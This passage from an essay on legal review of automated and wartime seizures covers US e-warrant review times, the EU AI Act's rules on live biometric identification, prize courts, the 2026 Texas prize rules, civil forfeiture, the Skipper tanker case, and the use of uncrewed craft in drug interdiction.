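In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), an officer had taken a driver to hospital and ordered a blood test without the driver's consent and without trying to get a warrant. Missouri argued that falling alcohol levels always justified testing without a warrant. The Supreme Court held instead that whether there is an emergency depends on the circumstances of each case, including how quickly the officer could have obtained a warrant. Chief Justice Roberts, writing separately, preferred a simpler rule that the officer must ask for a warrant if there is time to get one before anyone can draw the blood. His rule comes very close to making the review window, S, a legal test.

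Faster approval therefore shrinks the emergency exception. In 2007 Utah's highest court excused a search without a warrant in a blood-alcohol case, in which the urgency came largely from the slow business of applying in person. The state launched an electronic warrant system the next year. An officer picks a template and fills in the facts, the system alerts the judge on call by email, pager or text message, and the judge reads the application on a screen. Software handles the forms and messages, and people make the decisions. More than 40 states had some version of this by 2018. Police officers like electronic warrants because they no longer have to appear before a magistrate, according to Pearl (2023), in *On Warrants & Waiting*. (Asking a colleague to confirm the decision would be quicker still, but the colleague isn't independent.)

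Almost all of the time saved comes from faster communication. Reading was already quick. A 1985 study that de Figueiredo cites observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

Making it easier to apply for a warrant also brings more applications. Utah officers filed about 27 a day in 2017 and 42 a day in January 2020, and de Figueiredo suspects that the electronic system is one reason for the increase. An agency that sends evidence faster may therefore lose some of the time it saves to a longer queue.

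### How closely the judges looked

Utah's system also recorded, to the second, when a judge opened each application and when the judge decided it. De Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley analysed 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually.

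The median review time was three minutes overall, but 2 minutes 50 seconds for approvals and 6 minutes 54 seconds for refusals. Judges apparently open an application expecting to approve it and slow down when something looks wrong.

One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid in which officers could enter without knocking. The detailed affidavit was nearly 2,700 words long, so reading all of it in that time would have required about 15 times the average adult's reading speed. Another judge spent 39 seconds on a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The warrant named no owner, so taken literally it allowed the police to seize any such phone from anybody.

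Utah's judiciary disputes the findings. It says in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) that it pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers chose not to make its suggested corrections. The average review in its own data took about 12 minutes.

The 12-minute average and the three-minute median don't necessarily conflict, because a minority of very long reviews can raise the average far above the median. The researchers' own average was about 9 minutes, even after they removed 17 extreme cases.

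The choice between them matters for a queue because a lone reviewer who averages 9 minutes a case finishes fewer than seven an hour and could never keep up with 10 alarms an hour. But the Utah times include every minute an application was open, even when the judge was doing something else, so the average reading time was probably less than 9 minutes.

It is harder to say whether the judges decided correctly. They could have approved 98% of applications because nearly all of them were sound, or because they checked them carelessly. The researchers couldn't measure how many applications deserved approval, and they had no access to the text of the refused ones. They read 231 approved applications chosen at random and found several with very weak grounds. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and got permission to take DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would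 show.

Differences between judges are more informative. Some approved almost every application, while others in the same district approved less than 80%. Several officers told the researchers they had sometimes delayed an application until a more favourable judge was on duty. An agency's software could also learn to time its applications this way, unless someone outside the agency assigned the reviewer.

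The approval rate limits how many bad applications the judges could have caught. Even if every refusal at the first attempt was correct, the judges caught bad applications amounting to only 7% of all applications. For them to have caught 80% of the bad ones (the value of c in the earlier example), bad applications could have made up no more than about 9% of the total.

If the same judges received the raw flags from the example of the 10,000 boats, where 91% of the flagged boats were innocent, and still refused only 7%, they would clear at most 8% of the innocent flagged boats. Even if they never released a smuggler by mistake, the point at which review stops being worth the delay would fall from 58 to about 8. Judges would probably refuse far more flags once they saw how weak most of them were, but judges used to applications that officers have already investigated may take a while to notice.

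### Europe's rule for live face recognition

The EU's AI Act requires prior approval for the use of live remote biometric identification systems, which capture people's faces or other bodily features at a distance and immediately compare them with a database. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) contrasts this with later searches, which use recordings. The Act generally bans police from using live systems in public places, with what Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as three narrow exceptions. Roughly, police may use them to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to try to find suspects in serious crimes.

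Even in these cases, paragraph 3 of *Article 5* requires police to get permission from a court or an independent administrative authority for each use, and the decision is binding. *Prohibited AI Practices* explains that police must normally assess the effect on fundamental rights first, and must observe limits on the time, the area and the people they are looking for.

In an urgent case, police may switch the system on without permission, but they must ask for it within 24 hours. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*, limits this to situations that make it "effectively and objectively impossible" to get permission beforehand. Police must also explain why they did not ask earlier. If the authority refuses, police must stop using the system at once and delete the data and all the results.

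The 24-hour limit applies to the request, but the paragraph sets no deadline for the authority's answer, so police can in effect carry on while an urgent request is pending. They could put cameras outside a stadium for one evening and take them down before anyone had ruled. A refusal the next morning would require the matches to be deleted, but it could not undo a stop that officers had made because of a match.

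Permission also covers the use of the system, not each match. For illustration, if 50,000 people walk past the cameras and the system wrongly matches one in 10,000, it will flag five innocent people under a valid authorisation. No judge reviews any of these matches before an officer decides whether to make a stop. The Act forbids basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output, but it may be enough for an officer to compare the two faces and confirm the match.

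Article 26(10) of the Act sets a looser rule when police later search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person.

| | Live identification, Article 5(3) | Searches of recordings, Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court, or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review |
| May police start before asking? | Only in urgent cases | Yes |
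| Latest time to ask | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Exempt from approval | Nothing | A first identification of a possible suspect, based on verifiable facts tied to the offence |
| After a refusal | Stop at once; delete data and results | Stop at once; delete the personal data linked to the search |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

This is backwards by the logic of the yacht and the house. A wanted man may leave the station while police wait for permission, but a recording of him will still be available later. Lawmakers may have been stricter about live systems because these scan everyone who passes and can lead to a stop within moments. That is a good reason to be strict about live use, but it doesn't explain why police should be able to search a stored recording before asking for approval.

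Only the live rule, Article 5(3), applies for now. The 2026 amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it postponed the duties for a large class of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics among the fields affected, and the 48-hour rule is one of the postponed duties. The amendment did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so Article 5(3) still applies.

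Before the amendment, the digital rights group EDRi argued in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* that searches of recordings were in effect banned until each country updated its law to meet the Act's conditions. The postponement weakens this argument because the Act now doesn't require police to seek approval until December 2027. Data protection law and national rules still apply.

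### Approving a rule instead of a case

An authority that approves a set of cameras and a list of wanted people has not ruled on any individual who walks past. Some American warrants also start without a known suspect. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* describes how police use a "reverse warrant" to make a technology company hand over data on users who match facts such as the time and place of a crime. The Border Patrol's algorithm searches for unusual car journeys in much the same way, but it doesn't need to start from a crime.

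Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, goes further and does without court approval of individual targets. It concerns foreigners outside the United States whose messages the government can obtain through American companies. Under this scheme, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications to a special court each year. These set out the kinds of intelligence they want, together with written procedures for choosing targets and for searching, keeping and sharing the messages. The court decides whether the procedures comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Analysts then pick the targets, more than 260,000 of them in 2023, without going back to the court for each one. (Proposals for a court to approve drone strikes have used the same court as a model.)

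This approach suits automated interdiction because one ruling can cover any number of alarms. The court can take months over it, so there is no queue and it doesn't matter if S is zero. The court can also study what a judge with a single file would never see, such as how often the detector is wrong and whose boats it tends to flag.

But the court can't catch factual mistakes in a particular case. A number-plate camera may misread a digit, or an analyst may believe a man is in Karachi when he is in Chicago. And a fisherman who takes the smugglers' route because the fishing is good there would still fit the rule.

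The court also depends on an accurate description of the system. In 2011 the surveillance court learned that the National Security Agency had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year under section 702, because its equipment sometimes picked up messages in bundles. The court had approved the programme in earlier years without knowing this. It found part of the procedures inadequate, and the agency changed them. A similar problem would arise if a court approved a boat detector for a year and the developer updated the software during that time. The approval would need to specify the version and require the agency to return to the court after any significant change.

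People have long objected to permission of this kind. Pearl (2025), in *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights*, recalls the "general warrants" that let British forces enter any colonist's home and go through their possessions. The Fourth Amendment responded to them by requiring warrants to specify a particular place and particular things. A rule limited to unlit boats on one route at night is far narrower, but a fisherman who fits it is still worse off than if no court had been involved, because when he complains that the crew had no good reason to stop him, the agency can reply that a judge has already approved the reason.

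## Seize first, judge later: prize courts and forfeiture

Warships have long been able to capture merchant ships in wartime without a judge's permission, but the captor's state doesn't own the ship or its cargo until a court rules that the capture was lawful. Lawyers call the captured ship or cargo a prize, and they call this ruling condemnation.

Sovereigns set up the first prize courts to list captured goods so that the government received its full share, and protecting owners had little to do with it. Clapham (2021), in *Booty, Bounty, Blockade, and Prize*, cites a historian who traces these courts to thirteenth-century England and to France in 1400. But a court that must rule before ownership changes also gives the owner a place to object. People have made the decisions at every stage of this procedure, and they also decided on the ship seizures of 2025 and 2026.

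### From capture to sale

In the United States, the captain of the capturing warship puts an officer called a prize master and a small crew aboard the captured ship, or prize, to take it into port. The U.S. Code requires the captain to send the ship's papers, the ship's own master, and anyone else found aboard who seems to know who owns the ship or where it was going. If no superior has named a port, the captain must pick the one "most convenient in view of the interests of probable claimants".

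In port, the prize master reports to the US attorney, the district's federal prosecutor, and hands the witnesses over to the US marshal, who carries out the courts' orders. Under the U.S. Code, the prize master keeps the ship only until the court takes it, so the navy loses control before anyone argues about who should own the ship.

The U.S. Code requires the prosecutor to file the case "promptly". The nineteenth-century version, reproduced in *Title 54 Prize*, required it "immediately".

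Prize courts traditionally looked first at evidence from the ship itself. In *The Sir William Peel* (1866), the U.S. Supreme Court confined the first hearing to the ship's papers and the testimony of people found aboard. If these left the case unclear, a prize court could allow other evidence by ordering "further proof". These limits made it hard for a captor to win on the word of its own sailors.

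A captor who sent no witnesses from the captured ship could fail to get it condemned. In *The Nellie*, an 1863 Civil War case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, nobody from the captured ship had come in with it, and the captor gave no reason. The court questioned the commander of the capturing vessel, who could not show that the ship had broken the blockade or belonged to the enemy. Judge Betts refused to condemn the ship, but he kept it in custody and gave the government six months to find more evidence. In an automated system, this would be a timeout rule that continues the seizure by default.

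An owner who wants the ship back files a claim, and the court either condemns the ship or orders its return. After condemnation, the government sells the ship and the Treasury keeps the proceeds. The capturing crew once received a share, but Congress abolished prize money in 1899.

### The Texas rules of 2026

American courts have rarely used prize law since the Spanish-American War of 1898, but the war with Iran has revived interest in it. Since April 2026, US forces have seized several tankers linked to Iran, three of which were carrying about six million barrels of oil in total, according to the National Law Review (2026). On 23 September, Chief Judge Randy Crane of the federal Southern District of Texas, which includes Houston, adopted 57 rules for prize cases and a list of standard questions for captured crews.

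| Step | Who must act | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the court and hand over the ship's papers, electronic records and sworn answers | The capturing force | 60 days |
| File the case | The US attorney | 150 days after the property or its evidence reaches the district; the court can extend this for good cause |
| Claim the property | Owners and secured creditors | 14 days after the marshal carries out the court's warrant |
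| Answer the government's case | Anyone who has filed a claim | 21 more days |

If the 60 days run from the capture, and both the capturing force and the prosecutor use all their time, the case begins seven months after the ship was taken. The owner then has 14 days to file a claim, sworn under penalty of perjury. Judge Crane took that deadline from the ordinary rule for lawsuits against ships, but it is very short for an owner on another continent.

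The rules also make it difficult to add evidence. The capturing force and the court's commissioners, who question the crew, compile the initial record, and the court can decide the whole case on it. Crew members may have to answer under oath, one at a time, without a lawyer present. A claimant who wants to add evidence must swear that the record is substantially ambiguous and that the need is exceptional. In 1866, an unclear initial record was enough.

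The court can let the government sell crude oil before judgment if nobody has claimed to own it. It can also order a sale at any stage if it finds that the oil is likely to spoil or lose value. A claimant may instead get the oil back by posting a bond for its appraised value. An appeal does not by itself halt the court's decree. A private party must post a bond to halt it, but the government does not have to.

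The order took effect at once, although a separate notice called the rules "proposed" and invited comments until 23 October. The National Law Review reported no known prize case by that date, and nobody had reported one by early December. A practical obstacle is that a court could traditionally condemn only a ship within its own district. A tanker captured in the Indian Ocean may therefore have to come to Texas first, as law professors Michael Sturley and Thomas Lee point out in CBS News' *Trump administration reviving centuries-old prize law*.

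### How civil forfeiture differs

The government usually takes property without convicting anyone through civil forfeiture, a court case in which it claims ownership of property linked to an offence. The case is against the property itself, so the defendant can be a tanker or a car. The National Law Review compares civil forfeiture with prize proceedings, and most of the differences favour the captor in a prize case.

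| | Civil forfeiture | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove the case | The government, on the balance of probabilities | Historically the claimant, who had to show that the property was neutral and innocent |
| Owner who knew of no wrongdoing | Has a defence | Has no such defence; the court asks whether the property is enemy or neutral |
| Release in cases of hardship | Available | None, though the court may release perishable cargo against a bond |
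| Evidence | The parties can demand documents and testimony from each other | The record mostly closes once the court takes the ship |
| Costs if the owner wins | The owner can recover lawyers' fees | The owner recovers no fees and may have to pay for the ship's custody |

The second row matters most to third parties. A bank that lent money in good faith against an enemy's cargo can lose its entire claim to it, because a prize court doesn't consider whether the bank did anything wrong.

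Owners can also fail in civil forfeiture before anyone considers the merits, because they first have to show a real interest in the property. In June 2026 a federal appeals court held that legal title to a vessel did not by itself give the holders the right to contest its forfeiture, according to Brown Sims' *July 2026 Longshore Maritime Update No. 326* (2026). The holders had offered no evidence of paying for its insurance or other costs after agreeing to a deal over it. This test is sensible for exposing front companies but would be harsh on a poor fisherman whose boat has no papers. Barr and Colarossi (2026), in *High Seas Vessel Forfeitures Face Constitutional Headwinds*, expect owners in the "dark fleet", the tankers that trade under false flags and hidden ownership, to have trouble meeting the same requirement.

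### How soon a court must hear the owner

Civil forfeiture usually involves property much smaller than a tanker. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered how soon owners must get a hearing. Police in Alabama had seized Halima Culley's car after finding marijuana and a gun while her son was driving it, and Lena Sutton's car after finding methamphetamine while a friend was driving it. Alabama filed for forfeiture within two weeks in each case. Both women eventually won as innocent owners, but each went without her car for more than a year.

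They argued that the Constitution entitled them to an early, separate hearing on whether the police could keep the cars while the cases continued. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that due process requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a preliminary one. Courts judge timeliness by the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner pressed for a faster hearing, and how much the delay hurt the owner's case. Applying this test in 1983, the Court accepted an 18-month delay before the government filed for forfeiture.

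Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, wanted lower courts to use the three-part test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* to weigh the need for an early hearing. She pointed out that police forces often keep the proceeds of forfeiture and that many owners give up because fighting costs more than the car is worth. Early hearings are workable. In 2002 Sotomayor, then an appeals judge, wrote a ruling that required New York City to give owners a hearing soon after the police took their cars. Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but questioned whether modern civil forfeiture is compatible with due process at all.

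The owners caused part of the delay in Alabama. But the state filed soon enough to meet any reasonable deadline, and the women still went without their cars for more than a year. A filing deadline does little for an owner unless there is also a deadline for deciding the case, or an early chance to get the property back.

### The Skipper

The first big ship-forfeiture case of the current campaign began with a judge's approval. A federal magistrate judge in Washington signed a warrant to seize the tanker *Skipper* on 26 November 2025, and the Coast Guard boarded it on the high seas off Venezuela on 10 December, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia's *U.S. Unseals Warrant for Tanker Seized by Coast Guard*. The Maritime Executive's *Court Dismisses US Forfeiture Claim for Oil Tanker Seized off Venezuela* (2026) puts the seizure in November, perhaps because the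 judge signed the warrant that month. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In the Matter of the Seizure of the MT Skipper* confirms that officers carried out the warrant on 10 December and, in a footnote, commends the prosecutors for seeking approval before acting in international waters.

The *Skipper* was carrying about 1.8 million barrels of Venezuelan crude and sailing with a false claim of Guyanese registration. The government sued for the ship and the oil on 26 February 2026, 78 days after the seizure. It alleged that the ship had raised money for Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had broadcast false positions to hide its movements. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Seeks Forfeiture for Tanker and Oil Cargo Seized off Venezuela* (2026) reports that the complaint relied on satellite pictures and tracking data. People decided to seek the warrant, grant it and board the ship.

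By then the ship lay off Texas, and on 12 March the government asked to sell both the ship and the oil before any judgment. It had already spent $47 million on repairs, maintenance and storage, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Seeks Immediate Sale of Shadow Tanker After Landing Crude Oil Cargo* (2026). It valued the ship at $10 million and the oil at $120 million to $135 million. Judge Carl Nichols paused the sale of the ship but not of the oil, according to The Rio Times' *US Judge Drops Seized Venezuela Tanker Case* (2026). By July the government had sold the oil.

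The ship's owner, Windward Shipmanagement, had meanwhile asked Nichols to dismiss the case. The government had sued in Washington under a part of the U.S. Code that allows suits there over property "located in a foreign country". On 4 December 2026 Nichols ruled that the high seas are not a foreign country. The government had warned that such a ruling would leave no American court able to hear such cases. He answered that another law allows a case in whatever district the ship is brought to, but the government had kept the *Skipper* in international waters.

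Nichols dismissed the case for lack of a proper venue, so the government can appeal or sue again elsewhere. He did not decide whether the *Skipper* had carried Iranian oil. Almost a year after the seizure, the only judge to have considered the evidence against the ship was the one who signed the warrant, which required only probable cause.

### What a ruling is worth after the sale

The dismissal may allow the ship to go back to Windward, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Loses Bid to Sell Seized Oil Tanker in Sanctions Blow*. The oil is gone, so a court can return only money if its owner ever wins. In March the government proposed keeping the proceeds in an interest-bearing account until the case ended, but the December opinion does not explain where the money is now, as The Rio Times reports.

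Money compensates fairly well for seized oil, because the trader can buy another 1.8 million barrels if the price hasn't risen and the government sold at a fair price. But it is a poor substitute for a fishing boat during the fishing season, because the owner loses the catch even if they can buy the same boat back later.

Custody can also cost as much as the recovered property is worth, or more. In a prize case, an owner who gets the property back pays the custody costs unless the court orders otherwise. Most of the $47 million presumably went on the *Skipper* itself rather than its oil. The government was paying $15,000 a day to store the oil, which would have come to only about $1.2 million by the time it asked for the sale, even if it had paid that rate since the ship reached Texas in December. If the *Skipper* had been a prize and the court had left the custody costs on the ship, Windward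 could have won a $10 million ship with costs several times its value charged against it.

The cost of storage was only a weak reason for the government to sell the oil early, since a full year would have cost about $5.5 million, less than 5% of the oil's value. A fall in the oil price was a more serious risk. The ship was more expensive to keep than the oil, but Nichols refused to let the government sell it.

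The earlier comparison between holding a target and enforcing at once assumed that a favourable ruling undoes all the harm of the seizure, apart from the cost of the hold. If it restores only a share r of the loss, holding and then reviewing does less harm than immediate enforcement when

p·(c·r·H − h) > (1 − p)·f·E

If r = 0.5 and the other illustrative values for raw machine flags stay the same, immediate enforcement is better only when missing a smuggler does more than about 63 times the harm of a wrongful stop. With full restoration, the threshold was 147 times. At r = 0.125, innocent people lose as much from being held as they gain from the reviews, so the hold isn't worth having.

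An owner who wins on procedure may not get the property back immediately. Just after the Civil War, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the government's prize case against a ship and its cargo had failed, but it withheld them from the owner so that the government could sue again on different grounds. Under the U.S. Code today, a case can continue even if Windward takes the *Skipper* away during an appeal.

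### The captor's own court

Supporters of prize courts emphasise their speed. In civil forfeiture, other people with a claim on the property can join the case and slow it down, as the families of September 11 victims who hold court judgments against Iran did in the *Skipper* case. Prize procedure shuts most of these claimants out, so the government spends less on crew, fuel and insurance while it waits, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Moves to Revive Prize Courts for Vessel Seizures*.

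But the Texas rules don't require the government to start any faster. The government took 78 days to sue the *Skipper*, and the Texas rules would have allowed it 210. The time savings would come later, largely from hearing fewer people and less evidence.

A better argument for prize courts is that they give judges some role in wartime seizures. If a navy sinks a suspect ship, a court cannot return it. Even in the War of 1812, when the United States depended on privateers (privately owned ships licensed to capture enemy vessels), Congress refused to let them control what happened to their prizes. It left the procedure and the rules of evidence largely to judges, according to Lawfare.

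However, the judge still belongs to the captor's state. Israel's prize court in Haifa has dealt with ships that tried to break the blockade of Gaza. One was the *Estelle*, a Finnish-flagged ship seized in 2012. According to *How America Can Put Teeth in Its Blockade*, which argues for reviving prize law, the court held that international law still allowed the taking of prizes but that Israel had waited too long to bring the case. That ruling was a real check on the government, but Opinio Juris' *Prize Law Revisited* (2026) criticizes the court for accepting the security case for the blockade without seriously examining whether the blockade was lawful. The court has since condemned several ships from a 2025 flotilla. A national court seems much more willing to rule against its government for filing late than for fighting an unlawful war.

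In 1907, states meeting at The Hague agreed to create an International Prize Court to deal with this problem. It would have had 15 judges from different countries and heard appeals from national prize courts. In many cases a neutral shipowner could have appealed without waiting for a government to take up the case. If the national courts hadn't finished within two years of the capture, the owner could have gone straight to the international court. If the captor had already sold or destroyed a ship that it should have returned, the judges would have set the compensation.

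The International Prize Court never opened. The naval powers disagreed about the law it would apply, and the 1909 Declaration of London, which was meant to settle the rules, never came into force. In 1911 the House of Lords rejected the bill that would have let Britain join. Countries with large navies had the most to lose from an outside judge, and the court could not work without them.

Prize law may also be unsuited to modern wars. Nobody now accepts that an army may keep private enemy property because it captured it on land, and Clapham sees no good reason for a different rule at sea. He also objects that prize law would let a state that starts an unlawful war gain ownership of other people's ships. He proposes that the mere existence of a war should give no right to seize private property. Brett and Evans (2026), in *Prize Courts Are Still Good Law*, accept that the law survives but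 argue that reviving it reflects a misunderstanding of modern naval warfare.

The recent captures have been hard to classify. EJIL: Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area* describes the seizure of the tanker *Tifani* in the Indian Ocean in April 2026. The tanker had loaded oil in Iran and left before the United States announced its blockade, and US forces stopped it far from the blockaded area. After another seizure, American officials cited both sanctions, a peacetime measure, and the blockade, a wartime one. Ian Ralby, a maritime security expert who does not object in principle to reviving prize law, told CBS News that the government can't rely on both. The difference matters to the owner because an innocent-owner defence would be available in a peacetime case but not in a prize case.

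### Release against a bond

The peacetime law of the sea has a gentler procedure called prompt release. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state that detains a foreign ship over certain offences, chiefly illegal fishing and pollution, must release it once the owner posts a reasonable bond. If the state doesn't release the ship, the country whose flag it flies can complain to an international court. If the two countries don't agree on a court within 10 days of the detention, the complaint can go to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg.

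The tribunal's rules call for a hearing within 15 days of the application and a judgment within 14 days after the hearing ends. The judges decide only whether the ship should be released and how large the bond should be. The coastal state's own courts can still try the underlying case, with the bond taking the place of the ship. In the tribunal's first case, in 1997, the order for Guinea to release the tanker *Saiga* came 21 days after the application. Guinea had already unloaded the ship's fuel, so the tribunal counted the value of that fuel towards the security. Guinea still kept the ship until the end of February 1998.

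Prompt release returns a ship on bond before the state's case is decided, whereas a prize court makes the owner wait for the judgment. Prompt release works if the state mainly wants to be sure of collecting a fine. It would not suit a blockade meant to stop the oil from being delivered, and a bond does not make it safe to return a boat full of explosives. The United States has not joined the convention, so the procedure could not have helped the *Skipper*.

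A state can also defeat an application for prompt release by moving the ship. In August 2022 the navy of Equatorial Guinea intercepted the tanker *Heroic Idun* at Nigeria's request. The Marshall Islands, whose flag the ship flew, applied for prompt release that November but soon withdrew the application because Equatorial Guinea had handed the ship and crew to Nigeria. The crew did not go free until May 2023.

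The Marshall Islands then brought a separate claim for damages and won in May 2026, almost four years after the interception. The Maritime Executive's *UN Tribunal Awards $14M in Compensation for 2022 Seizure of VLCC* (2026) reports an award of just over $14 million, out of nearly $55 million claimed, while MarineLink's *ITLOS Ruling* gives the sum in euros. The award included about $4.2 million for the detention of the 26 crew members, based on $1,750 per person per day for 92 days.

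### Applying the design to machines

Suppose a port used software that could lock a suspicious container without human approval. Under a rule modeled on prize law, the software could hold the container but not dispose of it, and the agency that runs the software would have to bring each case to court, even if nobody claimed the goods. Civil War courts sometimes required proof from a captor even when no owner had appeared. The duty to go to court matters more when a machine can make hundreds of stops a day, because many owners will never find out why their goods are late, and others won't be able to afford a lawyer.

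The agency would also need a deadline for bringing a case to court. A container's lock could enforce it by opening automatically if no case had reached the court within, say, three days. No prize court could enforce a deadline this way with a tanker. The prosecutor in Texas can ask for more time after 150 days, but an agency that wanted more time for a container would have to persuade a judge before the lock opened. If the software locked more containers than the agency could take to court, the rest would unlock, which would give the agency a reason to reduce its false alarms.

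The old evidence rule is also useful here. It limited the first hearing to evidence from the ship, which excluded testimony from the captor's sailors, and it would likewise exclude the software's risk score. Under that rule, a court deciding whether to keep Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo's trailer, impounded after the stop in Texas, would have started with the cash, the parcels and his explanation. The pattern of his journeys could not have made up for the lack of contraband. But some offences leave no evidence in the vehicle, and the court would then have to order further proof and examine the software.

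The length of the hold has to depend on what is being held. A tanker's owner may manage without the ship for 150 days, but fish in a locked container may spoil within a week. American law already sets a far shorter limit for people, since police who arrest someone without a warrant must generally get a judge to confirm probable cause within 48 hours.

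## Stopping ships with uncrewed craft

A prize court can work only if people board the captured ship, collect its papers and sail it to port. The criminal courts that try drug smugglers also depend on boarding parties. But navies and coast guards now do part of this work with uncrewed craft, and much of the law on stopping ships is written for cases where the vessel making the stop has a crew.

### An ordinary stop

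On 11 August 2025 the US destroyer *Sampson* was patrolling a smuggling route in the eastern Pacific with a Coast Guard team aboard. Roberson (2025) reports in *Coast Guard, Navy Seize Nearly 1,300 Pounds of Cocaine in Eastern Pacific* that its crew noticed a boat with too many fuel barrels and packages on deck. Once they had authorisation, they launched a helicopter and an inflatable boat. The smugglers fled and started throwing packages overboard. Warning shots didn't stop them, so the helicopter crew, under Coast Guard direction, disabled the boat with gunfire, injuring nobody. Two teams boarded it, recovered 12 bales, confirmed with field tests that they contained cocaine, and took two people into custody. The boat was taking on water and was unsafe to tow, so the sailors moved the suspects to the destroyer and let the boat sink.

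In *Recent Changes in U.S. At-Sea Interdiction of Illicit Narcotics*, the lawyer Lewis (2026) explains that the Coast Guard was in charge because Congress made it a law enforcement agency as well as a military service, and generally bars the other services from civilian policing. Lewis also writes that the Coast Guard typically waits until a boat reaches US waters, where the service's powers are greatest. The *Sampson*'s crew didn't wait, and neither did the crew of the cutter *Stone* when it caught four boats south of the Galápagos.

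On the high seas, normally only the country whose flag a ship flies has authority over it, and anyone else needs that country's consent to board. The main exception in drug cases is a boat with no nationality. US drug law lets the Coast Guard treat a boat as stateless if its master, when asked, claims no nationality or names a country that won't confirm the claim. Agreements with other governments speed up requests for confirmation or consent, and the *Sampson* was acting under one with Ecuador.

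Such stops remain common. The US Coast Guard seized more than 511,000 pounds of cocaine in 2025, over three times its annual average, even as the US military began destroying other suspected drug boats from the air.

| Step | What people do in an ordinary stop | Can an uncrewed craft do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Find the boat and keep it in view | Yes |
| Hail | Order it to stop | Yes, by loudspeaker or radio |
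| Establish the flag and get consent | Read the markings, question the master, contact the flag state | Partly; it can photograph markings and relay questions |
| Warn and disable | Fire across the bow, then at the engines | Armed craft exist, but people did the shooting in the drug cases described here |
| Board | Climb on and take control | No |
| Search and test | Open the hold, sample the cargo | Only from outside, with sensors |
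| Keep people and evidence safe | Take them aboard a ship | No |
| Hand over to prosecutors | Deliver suspects, drugs and testimony | It can supply only recordings |

Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, describe some less obvious uses for uncrewed craft, mostly taken from US Navy plans. A craft could mark a suspect boat with paintballs or a radio tag, or approach it first to see whether anyone shoots. During a boarding, it could check under the hull for hidden compartments or watch the far side of the boat for people dropping cargo into the sea.

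### The Saildrone case

An uncrewed aircraft helped with a drug seizure as early as 2010. A US frigate in the eastern Pacific was test-flying a Fire Scout, a small robotic helicopter, when its radar picked up a fast boat. The Fire Scout followed the boat for hours. After the boat met a larger vessel, a team from the frigate boarded it and seized 60 kilograms of cocaine. Klein (2019), in *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles within the International Law Framework to Enhance Maritime Security*, takes this account from the legal scholar James Kraska.

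In the $81 million Caribbean seizure of October 2025, a drone boat again did the tracking and a Navy ship made the stop. Saildrone publicised the seizure on 4 August 2026, when it announced a $16.3 million Navy order to keep its craft in the region. West points out in *Saildrone USV credited in 81m cocaine interdiction* that the company did not publicise the seizure when it happened. Other press coverage, such as Barrett's *US Navy, Saildrone to use unmanned systems in expanded counternarcotics role* (2026), also relied on the company's release.

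The Navy had described the seizure two months earlier. Williams credited an uncrewed vessel with tracking the target and enabling the Navy ship to stop it, so the central claim doesn't rest on the company alone. He did not name the manufacturer, but Saildrone identifies the craft as one of its Voyagers, which are 10 metres long and can stay at sea for months. Neither account covers how long the drone followed the boat, what flag the boat flew, who boarded it or what happened to its crew, all of which a judge would want to know.

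The two accounts also differ on who runs the drones. Williams writes that his naval command has operated them since January 2025, while Saildrone writes that it has operated Voyagers in the region since 2023. Both could be true if company staff steer the craft and the Navy directs where they go.

The Navy plans to use uncrewed craft for more than surveillance. Williams expected "interceptor" drone boats to join the fleet in 2026. An exercise off Key West that April used uncrewed systems and artificial intelligence alongside crewed ships to find, track and "engage" captured drug boats, according to a caption published with Williams' article.

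### Who may order a ship to stop

A drone on the high seas probably needs no special permission to watch a boat. The legal dispute begins when it gives orders.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provides two relevant powers. The right of visit lets a warship board a foreign ship on the high seas on reasonable suspicion of piracy, slave trading or a few other grounds, including having no nationality. Drug smuggling isn't one of those grounds, so boarding a suspected smuggler with a genuine flag requires the flag state's consent. Hot pursuit lets a country chase a foreign ship onto the high seas for breaking the country's laws in its waters. The chase must begin with a signal to stop that the ship can see or hear, and must be continuous.

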